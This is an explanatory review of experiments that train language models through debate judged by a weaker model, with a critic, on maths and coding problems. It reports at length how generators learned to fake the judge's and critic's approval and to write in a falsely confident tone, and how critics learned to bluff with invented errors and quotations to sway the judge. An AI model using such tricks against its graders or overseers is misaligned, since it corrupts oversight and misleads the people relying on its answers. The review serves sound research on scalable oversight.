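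The task was to solve competition mathematics problems from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Half of the problems were used for training and half for validation. The runs with a judge used the reference answers only for measurement.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems on its own. The Flash-class model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of each run the judge was grading a model that was better at maths than it was. The judge's eight votes determined how the players split the reward, and a player lost some of its share if its critique or rebuttal exceeded a word limit.

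A single model plays both generator and critic, so training is split between the two roles. For each problem, the training algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and updates the model on those versions alone. So only about half of the training goes to writing solutions when the debate has a single critique, and about a third when it also has a rebuttal.

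Kenton and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with the reference answer. Because a persuasive argument can't make a wrong answer pass this check, the run gives an approximate upper bound on what the same model could learn from a judge.

### Why a falling coefficient counts as hacking

Kenton and colleagues count a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training as reward hacking. Chicco and Jurman (2020) explain in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that the coefficient is high only when a classifier does well in all four categories of verdict. The invented cases below, each with 100 answers, show what the MCC measures beyond the reward.

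| Case | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Share accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge early in training | 63 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 69% | 0.69 |
| Generator fools the judge | 69 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 93% | 0.33 |
| Critic fools the judge | 35 | 35 | 3 | 27 | 38% | 0.38 |
| Same judge, much better generator | 81 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 83% | 0.56 |

In the second case, the coefficient is (69 × 6 − 24 × 1) / √(93 × 70 × 30 × 7) = 390 / 1,169, or 0.33. The share accepted, which is the generator's reward, rises in the second case and falls in the third, while the coefficient falls in both.

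The coefficient also falls in the last case, where nobody has fooled the judge. The judge still accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, as it did early in training, but wrong answers have become rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports that the coefficient for a diagnostic test is likewise lower when a condition is very rare or very common, even if the test's error rates stay the same. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) notes that this dependence makes comparisons across datasets harder. The effect should be small here, because answer accuracy in these runs mostly stayed between about 65 and 75 per cent. Over that range, the coefficient of the judge in the table would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68.

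A judge's agreement with the truth could also decline because the generator is getting better at mathematics, without learning to exploit the judge. This second explanation is harder to dismiss than the first. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as both solvers and checkers, with no training against the checkers, and found that stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch. Strong solvers make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, whereas weak ones tend to contradict themselves. On mathematics, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95 per cent of correct solutions from both, and half of all solutions were correct, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth would be 0.65 for the weaker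 solver and 0.19 for the stronger one.

The generator's accuracy helps distinguish the two explanations. If the judge's agreement falls while the generator's accuracy rises, either explanation could be right. If reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, the generator is learning something that increases reward more than solving problems does.

### Reward, accuracy and agreement over training

When the generator was trained alone, its reward rose throughout, but its accuracy rose and then fell, and the judge's agreement with the truth declined steadily. When it was trained with a critic, its reward rose less, the judge's agreement with the truth stayed level for much longer, and accuracy rose and then held steady.

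| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Generator and critic | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Compared with the judge alone, debate raised peak accuracy by 2.11 percentage points and the answer checker raised it by 4.67. Debate's gain was therefore 45% of the answer checker's, which is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's abstract.

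That percentage is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences. A rough calculation from the reported intervals gives a range of about 15 to 75 per cent, and the upper bound comes from a single RLVR run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. If similarity between attempts cut the effective sample size to a quarter, the probability would be about 93 per cent. The comparison pools three baseline runs with different random seeds and four debate runs that differ in word limit or in the critic's prompt. The debate runs behaved alike, which is mildly reassuring about the choice of settings.

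Kenton and colleagues rightly put more weight on what happens after the peak. Finding the peak requires an answer key, so nobody could have picked out that checkpoint in practice, and the peak figure overstates the baseline's performance. A method that levels off and stays at 74 per cent is much more useful than one that passes through 72 per cent as it declines.

### How the lone generator won

After 30 per cent of training, the generator working alone was impersonating the judge or the absent critic in about 90 per cent of its solutions, and after 60 per cent, in nearly all of them. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the text it was reading must have caused this.

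One late solution combines these habits. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. The generator reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total over all subsets is 704.

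After reaching 128, the generator wrote several paragraphs imagining that the critic could find no flaw and the judge called the logic good. It ended by repeating that it was confident and that the answer was an "easy win". The real judge restated the argument approvingly and accepted the answer. It did not notice that it had placed letter 9 at the end of the typing order instead of the beginning.

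Some of this may be specific to the experiment's prompts. Even in the baseline, the judge's instructions describe a debate between Alice and Bob and explain that Bob, though absent, wins if Alice's answer is wrong. The standard prompt for writing solutions also warns that Bob will scrutinise the work. A generator with no opponent therefore still had the names of characters whose approval it could fake. A plainer grading prompt might have changed the tricks but probably would not have prevented them, since Kenton and colleagues report that a model trained alone learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried.

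They also found that exploits transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the RLVR model improved faster on the problems it trained on but did worse on new ones. The baseline's reward on new problems fell much less. They explain this by suggesting that a confident tone or a fake endorsement works on any problem, whereas a technique for counting subsets works on few. If so, a model could learn tricks from a small number of tasks on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them everywhere.

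### What changed with a critic present

Late in debate training, the generator no longer used impersonation or similar tricks in its solutions, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct at first, but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues tried two critic prompts, one asking for an honest broker who confirms correct solutions and one asking for the strongest case against the solution. Training produced the same behaviour with both, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

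Many of the critic's objections were sound, particularly those about skipped steps and unjustified claims. One debate, 65 per cent of the way through training, concerned three positive numbers whose product is 1. Their sum, E, and the sum of their reciprocals, F, add up to 8, and the problem was essentially to find the smallest possible value of E × F. The generator found a condition that E must satisfy, took the smallest E that satisfies it, about 3.62, and used that value to calculate E × F. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers meeting the problem's conditions have that sum. The judge checked the claim, agreed and rejected the solution.

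The judge never found the true minimum, despite a long attempt, but the critic had given it a fact that it could verify and that was enough to refute the answer. Supporters of debate expect a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model in this way. Other critiques were quibbles about wording or bluffs, which usually did not mislead the judge in the standard set-up.

### Could slower learning explain the difference?

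If the effects of debate's lower learning rate and divided training multiplied, a full debate run would correspond to the first eighth of a baseline run, when the baseline might also show no problems. The published comparison does not include a baseline trained at the lower rate, which would have tested this directly.

Two other results count against the idea that debate only delayed the collapse. Kenton and colleagues let generators play against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later generators won more often against a given critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and critics improved until about 25 per cent. After that, neither side made consistent progress, and the two did not cycle through strategies to counter each other. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time. If debate had only delayed the collapse, accuracy would still have been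 rising or would have begun to fall. But the comparison covers only checkpoints 5 per cent of the run apart, so it could miss a slow drift.

In the other result, the same form of debate lost agreement with the truth much faster with a weaker judge than with the standard one. Slow learning was therefore not enough to protect a judge from exploitation. It may still explain part of the difference from the baseline, and perhaps some of the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

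### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, leaving it little chance of solving a problem itself. As they expected, the judge then depended more on the debate. Agreement with the truth held up best when the generator could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. Accuracy followed the same order.

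The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose agreement was already stable. With the weakened judge, it raised accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge without a rebuttal. Agreement started lower but declined at a similar rate, which led Kenton and colleagues to suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

In one example from this set-up, the generator used the extra turn to answer the critic. It had correctly solved a problem about two numbers x and y with xʸ = yˣ. The critic found no error but told the judge to look hard at one of the derivatives. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and restated what followed from it. The judge, which had room for only a few sentences, accepted the solution.

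A reply like this mainly protects correct answers from empty objections. The weakened judge needed that protection because critics easily swayed it by inventing quotations and errors. The generator's rebuttals had flaws too, growing more emphatic and accusatory over training, and Kenton and colleagues call the outcome only tentatively encouraging. Adding a rebuttal also cuts the share of training spent on solutions from a half to a third, so some of its apparent benefit could again come from slower learning.

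### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to deceive by solving the problem privately, choosing a subtle error such as a wrong sign, and presenting a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Training taught the generator to ignore the instruction to make deliberate mistakes. Accuracy started far lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, and late in training the solutions looked like those of a generator with the ordinary prompt. This is probably because solving the problem is at first an easier way to win votes than defending a deliberate mistake.

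This happened with and without a critic, so it is evidence about how reward affects instruction-following more than about debate. As before, agreement with the truth lasted longer with debate, and peak accuracy was higher. With the weakened judge and no critic, the deceptive prompt even slowed the exploitation, apparently because the generator spent the first fifth of training learning to ignore the prompt.

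In another run, the critic was also instructed to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong answers and attacking correct ones. Its reward discouraged the first but encouraged the second. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training, and the judge kept believing them. The generator's peak accuracy was nevertheless about the same as in an ordinary debate, which supports the view that a dishonest critic can still be useful for training.

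Prompting a model to deceive creates only a mild form of misalignment, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The model had no reason to deceive except that it was asked to, and no reason to avoid trying honest answers. A model that had learned to deceive, and that avoided honest answers so that training could not reinforce them, would be a much harder test.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

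The critic's reward levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the generator, trained only the critic, and this time used the reference answers in its reward. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly stating whether the solution was right, and in the other, for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict.

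The critic learned the first task reasonably well, including on new problems, but its reward rose only slowly on the second. The model could evidently tell many right answers from wrong ones, but it had trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its initial view. They did not examine these transcripts in detail, so the cause is unknown.

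The second task was also harder in one respect, because the critic had to defend correct solutions, whereas in an ordinary debate it only attacks. Even so, the slow progress suggests that the main limitation may be the judge's ability to recognise a good argument, which may be one reason debate fell short of the RLVR result.

The experiment also separates what a protocol permits from what models learn to do under it. The complexity results for debate describe what a judge could certify if the players argued perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that work on supervising stronger models should focus on learning instead.

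### A rule about the final answer

The judge was instructed to decide whether the generator's final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This made it easy to score the judge against an answer key, but it made the judge's job harder. If the critic proves that a step in the solution is invalid, it would win a contest about reasoning, but the final answer might still be right by luck or by another route. The judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. Kenton and colleagues recognise that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

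A judge that solves the problem itself brings its own mistakes into the grading. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often work out a reference solution and compare it with the one they are grading. When checkers wrongly rejected solutions to hard problems, their reference solution contained an error in 39.1 per cent of cases.

A transcript from the deception experiment shows how precarious a correct verdict can be. The problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are all different. The generator answered 1,024, which did not follow from its own working (the correct answer is 4,096). The judge calculated the eighth root as about 1.78, when it is about 2.38, and so thought the values were all different. Later it claimed that 1,024 was the known official answer. It rejected the solution only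 after recalculating and noticing that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and without that correction its verdict would have been wrong.

Judging individual steps might suit a weak judge better. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, had models check their own solutions step by step. They classified a consistently higher share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing the solutions. This support is limited, because a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so only the excess reflects skill at finding errors. Judging by steps would also let the critic win against correct answers by finding harmless gaps.

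The experiment's instructions to the judge were not entirely consistent with the answer key. The judge had to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, even if the final answer was right. Following this instruction would therefore lower the judge's agreement with the key.

### How far the result carries

Mathematics problems have definite answers, and the faulty step in a bad argument can be identified. Debate is meant for tasks such as open-ended research, long summaries and value judgements, where it may be much harder to tell a persuasive objection from a sound one. Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on such tasks with a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. This would show whether the smaller judge's verdicts drift away from the stronger judge's, but not whether both judges make the same errors.

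The judge was also only modestly weaker than the generator. It could solve two thirds of the problems itself, while the best debate-trained generator could solve three quarters. A person supervising a superhuman system would be much further behind.

Other judges may respond to debate differently. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the drop fell just short of statistical significance. People also gained from debates that did not help weaker models. Results from a single AI judge may therefore not hold for other models, and may understate how much debate can help human judges.

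The judge and the model in training both came from the Gemini family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and more so when they share a developer or base architecture or are individually accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models assessed the same fixed claims, and both models accepted 13.3 per cent of the false ones. According to the paper, errors may be even more correlated when one model judges another's output.

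The generator, critic and judge come from the same model family, and it is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. Shared mistakes make all three more likely to miss a wrong answer, which puts debate at a disadvantage. The mathematics results already count these failures, because answers are checked against a key, and debate still did well. But a generator may also be better at predicting what a judge from its own family will believe, in which case a judge from another family might have been harder to exploit even without a critic. Repeating both kinds of training with a judge from another family would help settle this.

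The debates also had no subclaim queries or cross-examination. The judge had to weigh a complete solution against an objection of at most 150 words, so the results reflect what an opponent adds when the dispute cannot be narrowed further.

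## When the critic learns to fool the judge

In the debates just described, the judge stayed accurate partly because the critic had to be brief. Kenton and colleagues first tried debate without limiting the length of the critiques, and the critic took over from the generator in exploiting the judge. The critiques grew much longer, and because the judge tended to believe long arguments, the critic was soon winning on almost every problem.

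A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, recorded the same shift in more detail in another 2026 experiment.

### A judge that rejects correct answers

The MATS team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, to play both generator and critic. The judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and in some runs it was the Qwen model itself. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Each message, and each stretch of private reasoning, could be at most 768 tokens long, or roughly 500 words. The team compared four kinds of training:

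- consultancy, in which the generator answers and the judge decides without hearing from a critic
- a two-turn debate, with an answer and a critique
- a four-turn debate, with an answer, a critique, a reply from the generator and a closing statement from the critic
- RLVR, with an answer checker in place of the judge

With the small judge, the generator's accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs. It ended lowest under consultancy and highest under RLVR, with the two debate runs in between. With Qwen as judge, the four runs ended close together. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfect at the start, so a critic had little to add.

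The judge's verdicts became less accurate even as the answers improved. In the four-turn debate with the small judge, accuracy fell sharply after about 50 of the 100 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeating that the work was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof, whether or not it had found an error. The team called these spurious critiques. In the four-turn debate, the critic also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then to denounce it in the closing statement, when the generator could no longer reply. The early agreement left the generator with nothing to rebut.

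The accuracy gains are weak evidence for debate. The team ran each kind of training with only one random seed and put more effort into tuning the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered this dataset before training, and they suspect the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to solve problems in fewer tokens. The evidence of critic hacking is stronger because the hacking appeared with both judges and in Google DeepMind's trial runs, which used different models and problems.

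### Why the critic attacks sound work

The MATS team thinks this happens because the critic earns nothing extra for being honest and speaks last in both versions of the debate. Kenton and colleagues, whose two-turn debates also let the critic speak last, think this advantage is partly desirable because it forces the generator to write a very convincing solution.

A judge can resist a false criticism if it can check it. In one of the Google DeepMind debates, the problem was to find every x for which log₂x, 1 + log₄x and log₈4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The generator correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed there was an "outcome-changing error", saying the generator had contradicted itself when it ruled out x = 1. The judge worked out that x = 1 gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, which do not form a geometric sequence, and accepted the solution.

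Google DeepMind's weakened judge had no room for a check like this, and the critic's invented quotations easily swayed it. The critic also falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge was fooled despite instructions to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

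*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the judge in debates without training. Debate improved verdicts for three of five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's opinion instead of summarising it. Training a critic against a judge that accepts its claims unchecked gives the critic an incentive to bluff.

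### Why the generator can keep improving

A generator can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers, because common training algorithms compare each answer with other answers to the same problem. The MATS team had the generator attempt each problem eight times and subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward, which cancelled out the overall level of reward. Training then made the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

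Suppose that six of the eight answers are correct. The invented figures below show what the generator would learn, on average, under four judges.

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Average reward | Correct answer, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before critic hacking | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| After critic hacking | 20% | 5% | 0.16 | +0.04 | −0.11 |
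| Fooled equally about all answers | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Fooled more about correct answers | 5% | 20% | 0.09 | −0.04 | +0.11 |

Critic hacking cuts the judge's agreement with the truth from 85 to 39 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. But correct answers still score higher than wrong ones, so the generator learns to give correct answers about a quarter as fast.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. For the four judges in the table, this gap is 0.6, 0.15, 0 and −0.15. If the gap is positive, accuracy eventually approaches 100 per cent, and noise only slows learning. If it is zero, the generator learns nothing, and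 if it is negative, the generator gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction by training a small model to write Python programs while randomly corrupting its rewards.

False rejections, which a dishonest critic causes, are especially harmful late in training. In the same model, if the judge never rejects a correct answer, ten times as much training eventually cuts the share of wrong answers about a hundredfold. If it sometimes rejects correct answers, the same increase in training cuts that share only about tenfold.

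### When the learning stops

The generator stops learning if the critic wins too often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, notes that when all eight answers to a problem receive the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. With a single yes-or-no verdict on each answer, the second judge in the table would reject all eight about 24 per cent of the time. If the critic improved until the judge accepted only 2 per cent of correct answers and 0.5 per cent of wrong ones, the judge would reject all eight 88 per cent of the time. Averaging eight independent votes per answer, as Kenton and colleagues did, would reduce that to about 35 per cent, because an answer that wins even one vote scores higher than those that win none.

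The gap can also turn negative. A long, careful solution gives the critic more steps to misquote than a short, confident guess does. If that makes correct solutions easier to discredit, training will favour the guesses.

A positive gap is not always enough either, because it averages over all wrong answers. As with the earlier condition for deterring an exploit, training can still reinforce one kind of wrong answer if the judge accepts it more often than correct answers. Rad and colleagues tested random errors, which contain no such pattern for the generator to find.

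Critic hacking can do more than slow the generator down. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed during training in Google DeepMind's trial runs without length limits. Losing the training signal alone should have left accuracy roughly level, so the remaining signal may have favoured wrong answers. Alternatively, learning to bluff may have damaged the model's ability to solve problems, since the same weights played both roles. Kenton and colleagues do not identify the cause. The MATS runs ended about 50 steps after the judge's verdicts began to deteriorate, which may have been too early to see a collapse.

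A dishonest critic is therefore tolerable only while correct answers keep their advantage. On tasks without an answer key, developers could not easily tell when that advantage had disappeared.

### Limiting the critic's length

Word limits are the simplest remedy in debate training and have the best record. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three prevented the collapse. The critic could still reason privately at any length before writing.

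At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive, used bold type for emphasis and occasionally dominated the debate, but the generator's accuracy held. The MATS critics could write several times as much and overwhelmed a weaker judge. These results suggest that the safe length depends on the judge, but no experiment has varied both length and judge.

A word limit also makes some honest objections impossible. In a hundred words, a critic can say that a particular value cannot occur, but perhaps cannot explain how three individually reasonable steps conflict.

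A limit also doesn't change what the critic is rewarded for. Even under the limits, critics wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". A more capable critic might find short tricks that work as well as the long ones did. Because the researchers had the answers to the problems, they could also tell that their limits worked. On open-ended research, a developer would have to choose a limit without that check.

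### Changing who speaks last

Giving the generator the final word removes the critic's advantage of speaking last. In the three-turn debates at Google DeepMind, this helped the weakened judge and made no difference to the standard one. The four-turn MATS debate also included a rebuttal, but the critic spoke again after it, and the small judge's verdicts got much worse. The contrast suggests that the order of turns matters more than their number, though the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this.

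Speaking last can also help the generator mislead the judge. In Google DeepMind's work, the generator's rebuttals became accusatory and full of capital letters, even though the judge was instructed to disregard who spoke last. In debates without training, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the rebuttals barely changed the judge's scores. This may not hold during training, where critics have learned to bluff and the generator has more false objections to answer.

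The MATS team suggests having both sides write closing statements at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's, but it has not reported testing this. The rule would prevent the critic from tailoring a closing attack to the generator's last message. The critic could still save a new accusation for its closing statement, and the generator would have to guess what it was. Banning new points in closing statements would prevent this if the judge could enforce the ban. Simultaneous closing statements would not help in a two-turn debate, because the critic has to read the answer before criticising it.

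### Penalising false objections

The team's other suggestion is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the generator can show that an objection is spurious. This would address the incentive directly, but it is also untested. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which objections are spurious. The generator would benefit from calling every objection spurious, and a judge that believes a false objection is unlikely to penalise the critic for it.

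An invented example shows how accurate the decision would have to be. Suppose that winning a debate earns the critic 1, conceding earns it 0.1, and a bluff wins 60 per cent of the time. If the penalty falls on a quarter of bluffs, it must exceed 2 before conceding gives a higher average reward than bluffing. At that size, wrongly penalising 10 per cent of true objections would reduce an honest critic's reward by an average of 0.2 per objection, and it might stop raising objections it is less sure of.

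*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) tested a related idea, called meta-verification, in a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. A second check examines the problems that a proof-checking model reports. According to the paper, this largely reduced the number of imaginary problems. However, the proof checker was trained to be accurate, whereas a debate critic has an incentive to invent flaws and would be trained to get them past the meta-verifier.

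Kenton and colleagues tried a milder change, letting debates end in a draw, which gives a critic an alternative to attacking a sound solution. In preliminary runs, training with draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

### Checking a single fault from outside

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside validator instead of a judge that can be persuaded. In this method, Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, the critic names one specific fault and wins if the validator confirms that it is real. Otherwise, the generator wins.

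They first applied this to short biographies. The critic picks a sentence and states the suspected error in at most eight words. The validator first checks that the sentence makes the disputed claim, so the critic cannot win by inventing a claim. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. In one example, the untrained critic disputed a true statement about a scholar's career. After training, it picked out a false statement that she had led a prayer in a mosque, when the prayer took place in a church hall.

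For programming tasks, the critic writes a test input, and the validator runs it on both the generator's program and a reference program. If the outputs differ, the critic wins. One generated program was supposed to enlarge a drawing but erased it. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where the mistake did not show, while the trained critic used a filled one.

Like the earlier formula, the method takes an answer's lowest score after any critique, but that score now depends on whether the alleged fault exists rather than on whether a judge believes it does. A false objection therefore cannot lower a correct answer's score unless the validator makes a mistake.

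When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of factual claims that were correct rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3 per cent, and checking every claim reached 86.7 per cent but needed almost six times as many checks. These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the same fact-checking system supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the generator could have benefited from that system's errors. The programming gains, measured on separate benchmarks, were smaller. The average score of a model already tuned to follow instructions rose from 55.1 to 56.6.

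Wu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using the smaller Qwen3-4B. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random labels, accuracy fell to 60.7 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9. When they kept the validator but froze the critic, accuracy reached 82.5 per cent, against 81.7 with a trained critic. But the generator facing the frozen critic reached that score partly by making fewer claims, averaging 17.8 correct facts per biography against 21.6 with the trained critic. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent as the generator adapted, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 per cent.

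These experiments support training an opponent when something reliable can check its accusations. They are not evidence that debate protects a judge from persuasion, because the validator doesn't evaluate arguments. Debate is meant for questions that an encyclopedia or test program can't settle.

The first step of the biography check, confirming that the disputed claim appears in the text, could still be useful in debate because it doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. A program that compared the critic's quotations with the generator's solution could catch the invented quotations that swayed the weakened judge at Google DeepMind, without limiting how much an honest critic could say. It would not catch a critic that quotes a correct step accurately and calls it wrong. Kenton and colleagues did not include such a check.

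## Whether an untrained critic or a better fixed judge does as well

In the debate runs at Google DeepMind, the judge read a second opinion on every answer, and the model writing that opinion kept training to win the debate. Comparing these runs with a judge working alone cannot show whether the second opinion or the training kept the verdicts accurate. An untrained critic would provide a second opinion without that training, and would have less incentive to mislead the judge. A good enough fixed judge might not need a critic at all.

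### Selection as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to vary the pressure on each player separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques, and a weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The judge answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the solution's score. For each question, the nested procedure had five steps:

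1. Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, and then 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculated the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques at random and kept the most damaging one. With m = 1, this is the plain average over all 50 critiques.
4. They used these averages to calculate how often each solution would win if the generator drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest average.
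5. They checked the solutions against the true answers and calculated how often the winner was correct.

A solution ranked r among the N in the pool, counting from the lowest score, wins with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. The highest-scoring of 50 solutions therefore wins 2 per cent of the time when n = 1 and 18 per cent when n = 10. The last three steps are calculations on stored results, so the group could change n and m without running the models again.

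Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brought the cost to about $500 per question, which kept the experiment small. The main results cover 28 questions that Sonnet usually failed but sometimes solved. They came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, puzzles about transforming coloured grids; and miniF2F-Lean, mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

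With the judge alone, stronger selection led to overoptimization on LiveCodeBench, where the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell. On ARC-AGI-1, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an untrained critic lowered the judge's scores and raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but reduced it on Lean, where the generator won more debates with worse proofs.

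The group also gave Sonnet extra thinking tokens to match the length of the longest debates. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking helped more than debate on Lean. Writing formal proofs may depend more on long, careful work than on criticism.

Optimising the critic, by keeping the most damaging of ten critiques, made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. The group found the same pattern with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen with less regard to difficulty. The samples were too small to detect a modest effect, so the group does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mainly by finding an input on which the program fails.

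One of these questions requires a program to calculate the expected number of steps for a random walk to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. Sonnet guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), which fits the one sample answer. A weak critique calculated 6 steps for N = 2 and M = 1, and noted that the formula also gives 6. A strong critique calculated 4 for the same case. The judge scored the solution 0.59 after the weak critique and zero after the strong one.

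The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The strong critique included a case that refutes the formula, but its calculation was wrong, and a judge limited to one word could not work through the calculation. Selecting critiques by their effect on such a judge favours confident counterexamples, whether or not their numbers are right.

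Even without optimisation, the untrained critic was an average over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post separated the effect of averaging more critiques from the effect of picking the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A generator in training usually faces a single critique per attempt, so these results are better evidence for a panel of untrained critics than for one.

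### When a judge benefits from criticism

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested untrained critics without any selection. The critic read a solution, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its view. In the main baseline, consultancy, the generator defended its solution without a critic.

They scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong ones. The F1 for each class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of answers in the class that the judge identifies, FP the number it wrongly puts in the class, and FN the number it misses. If 60.8 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 60.8 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for correct answers and zero for wrong ones.

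Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points of macro-F1 in three of five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge cut one of the 14-point gains to 7.3 by improving the consultancy result. The researchers later added three pairings on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which also gives scores for a judge that read only the answer:

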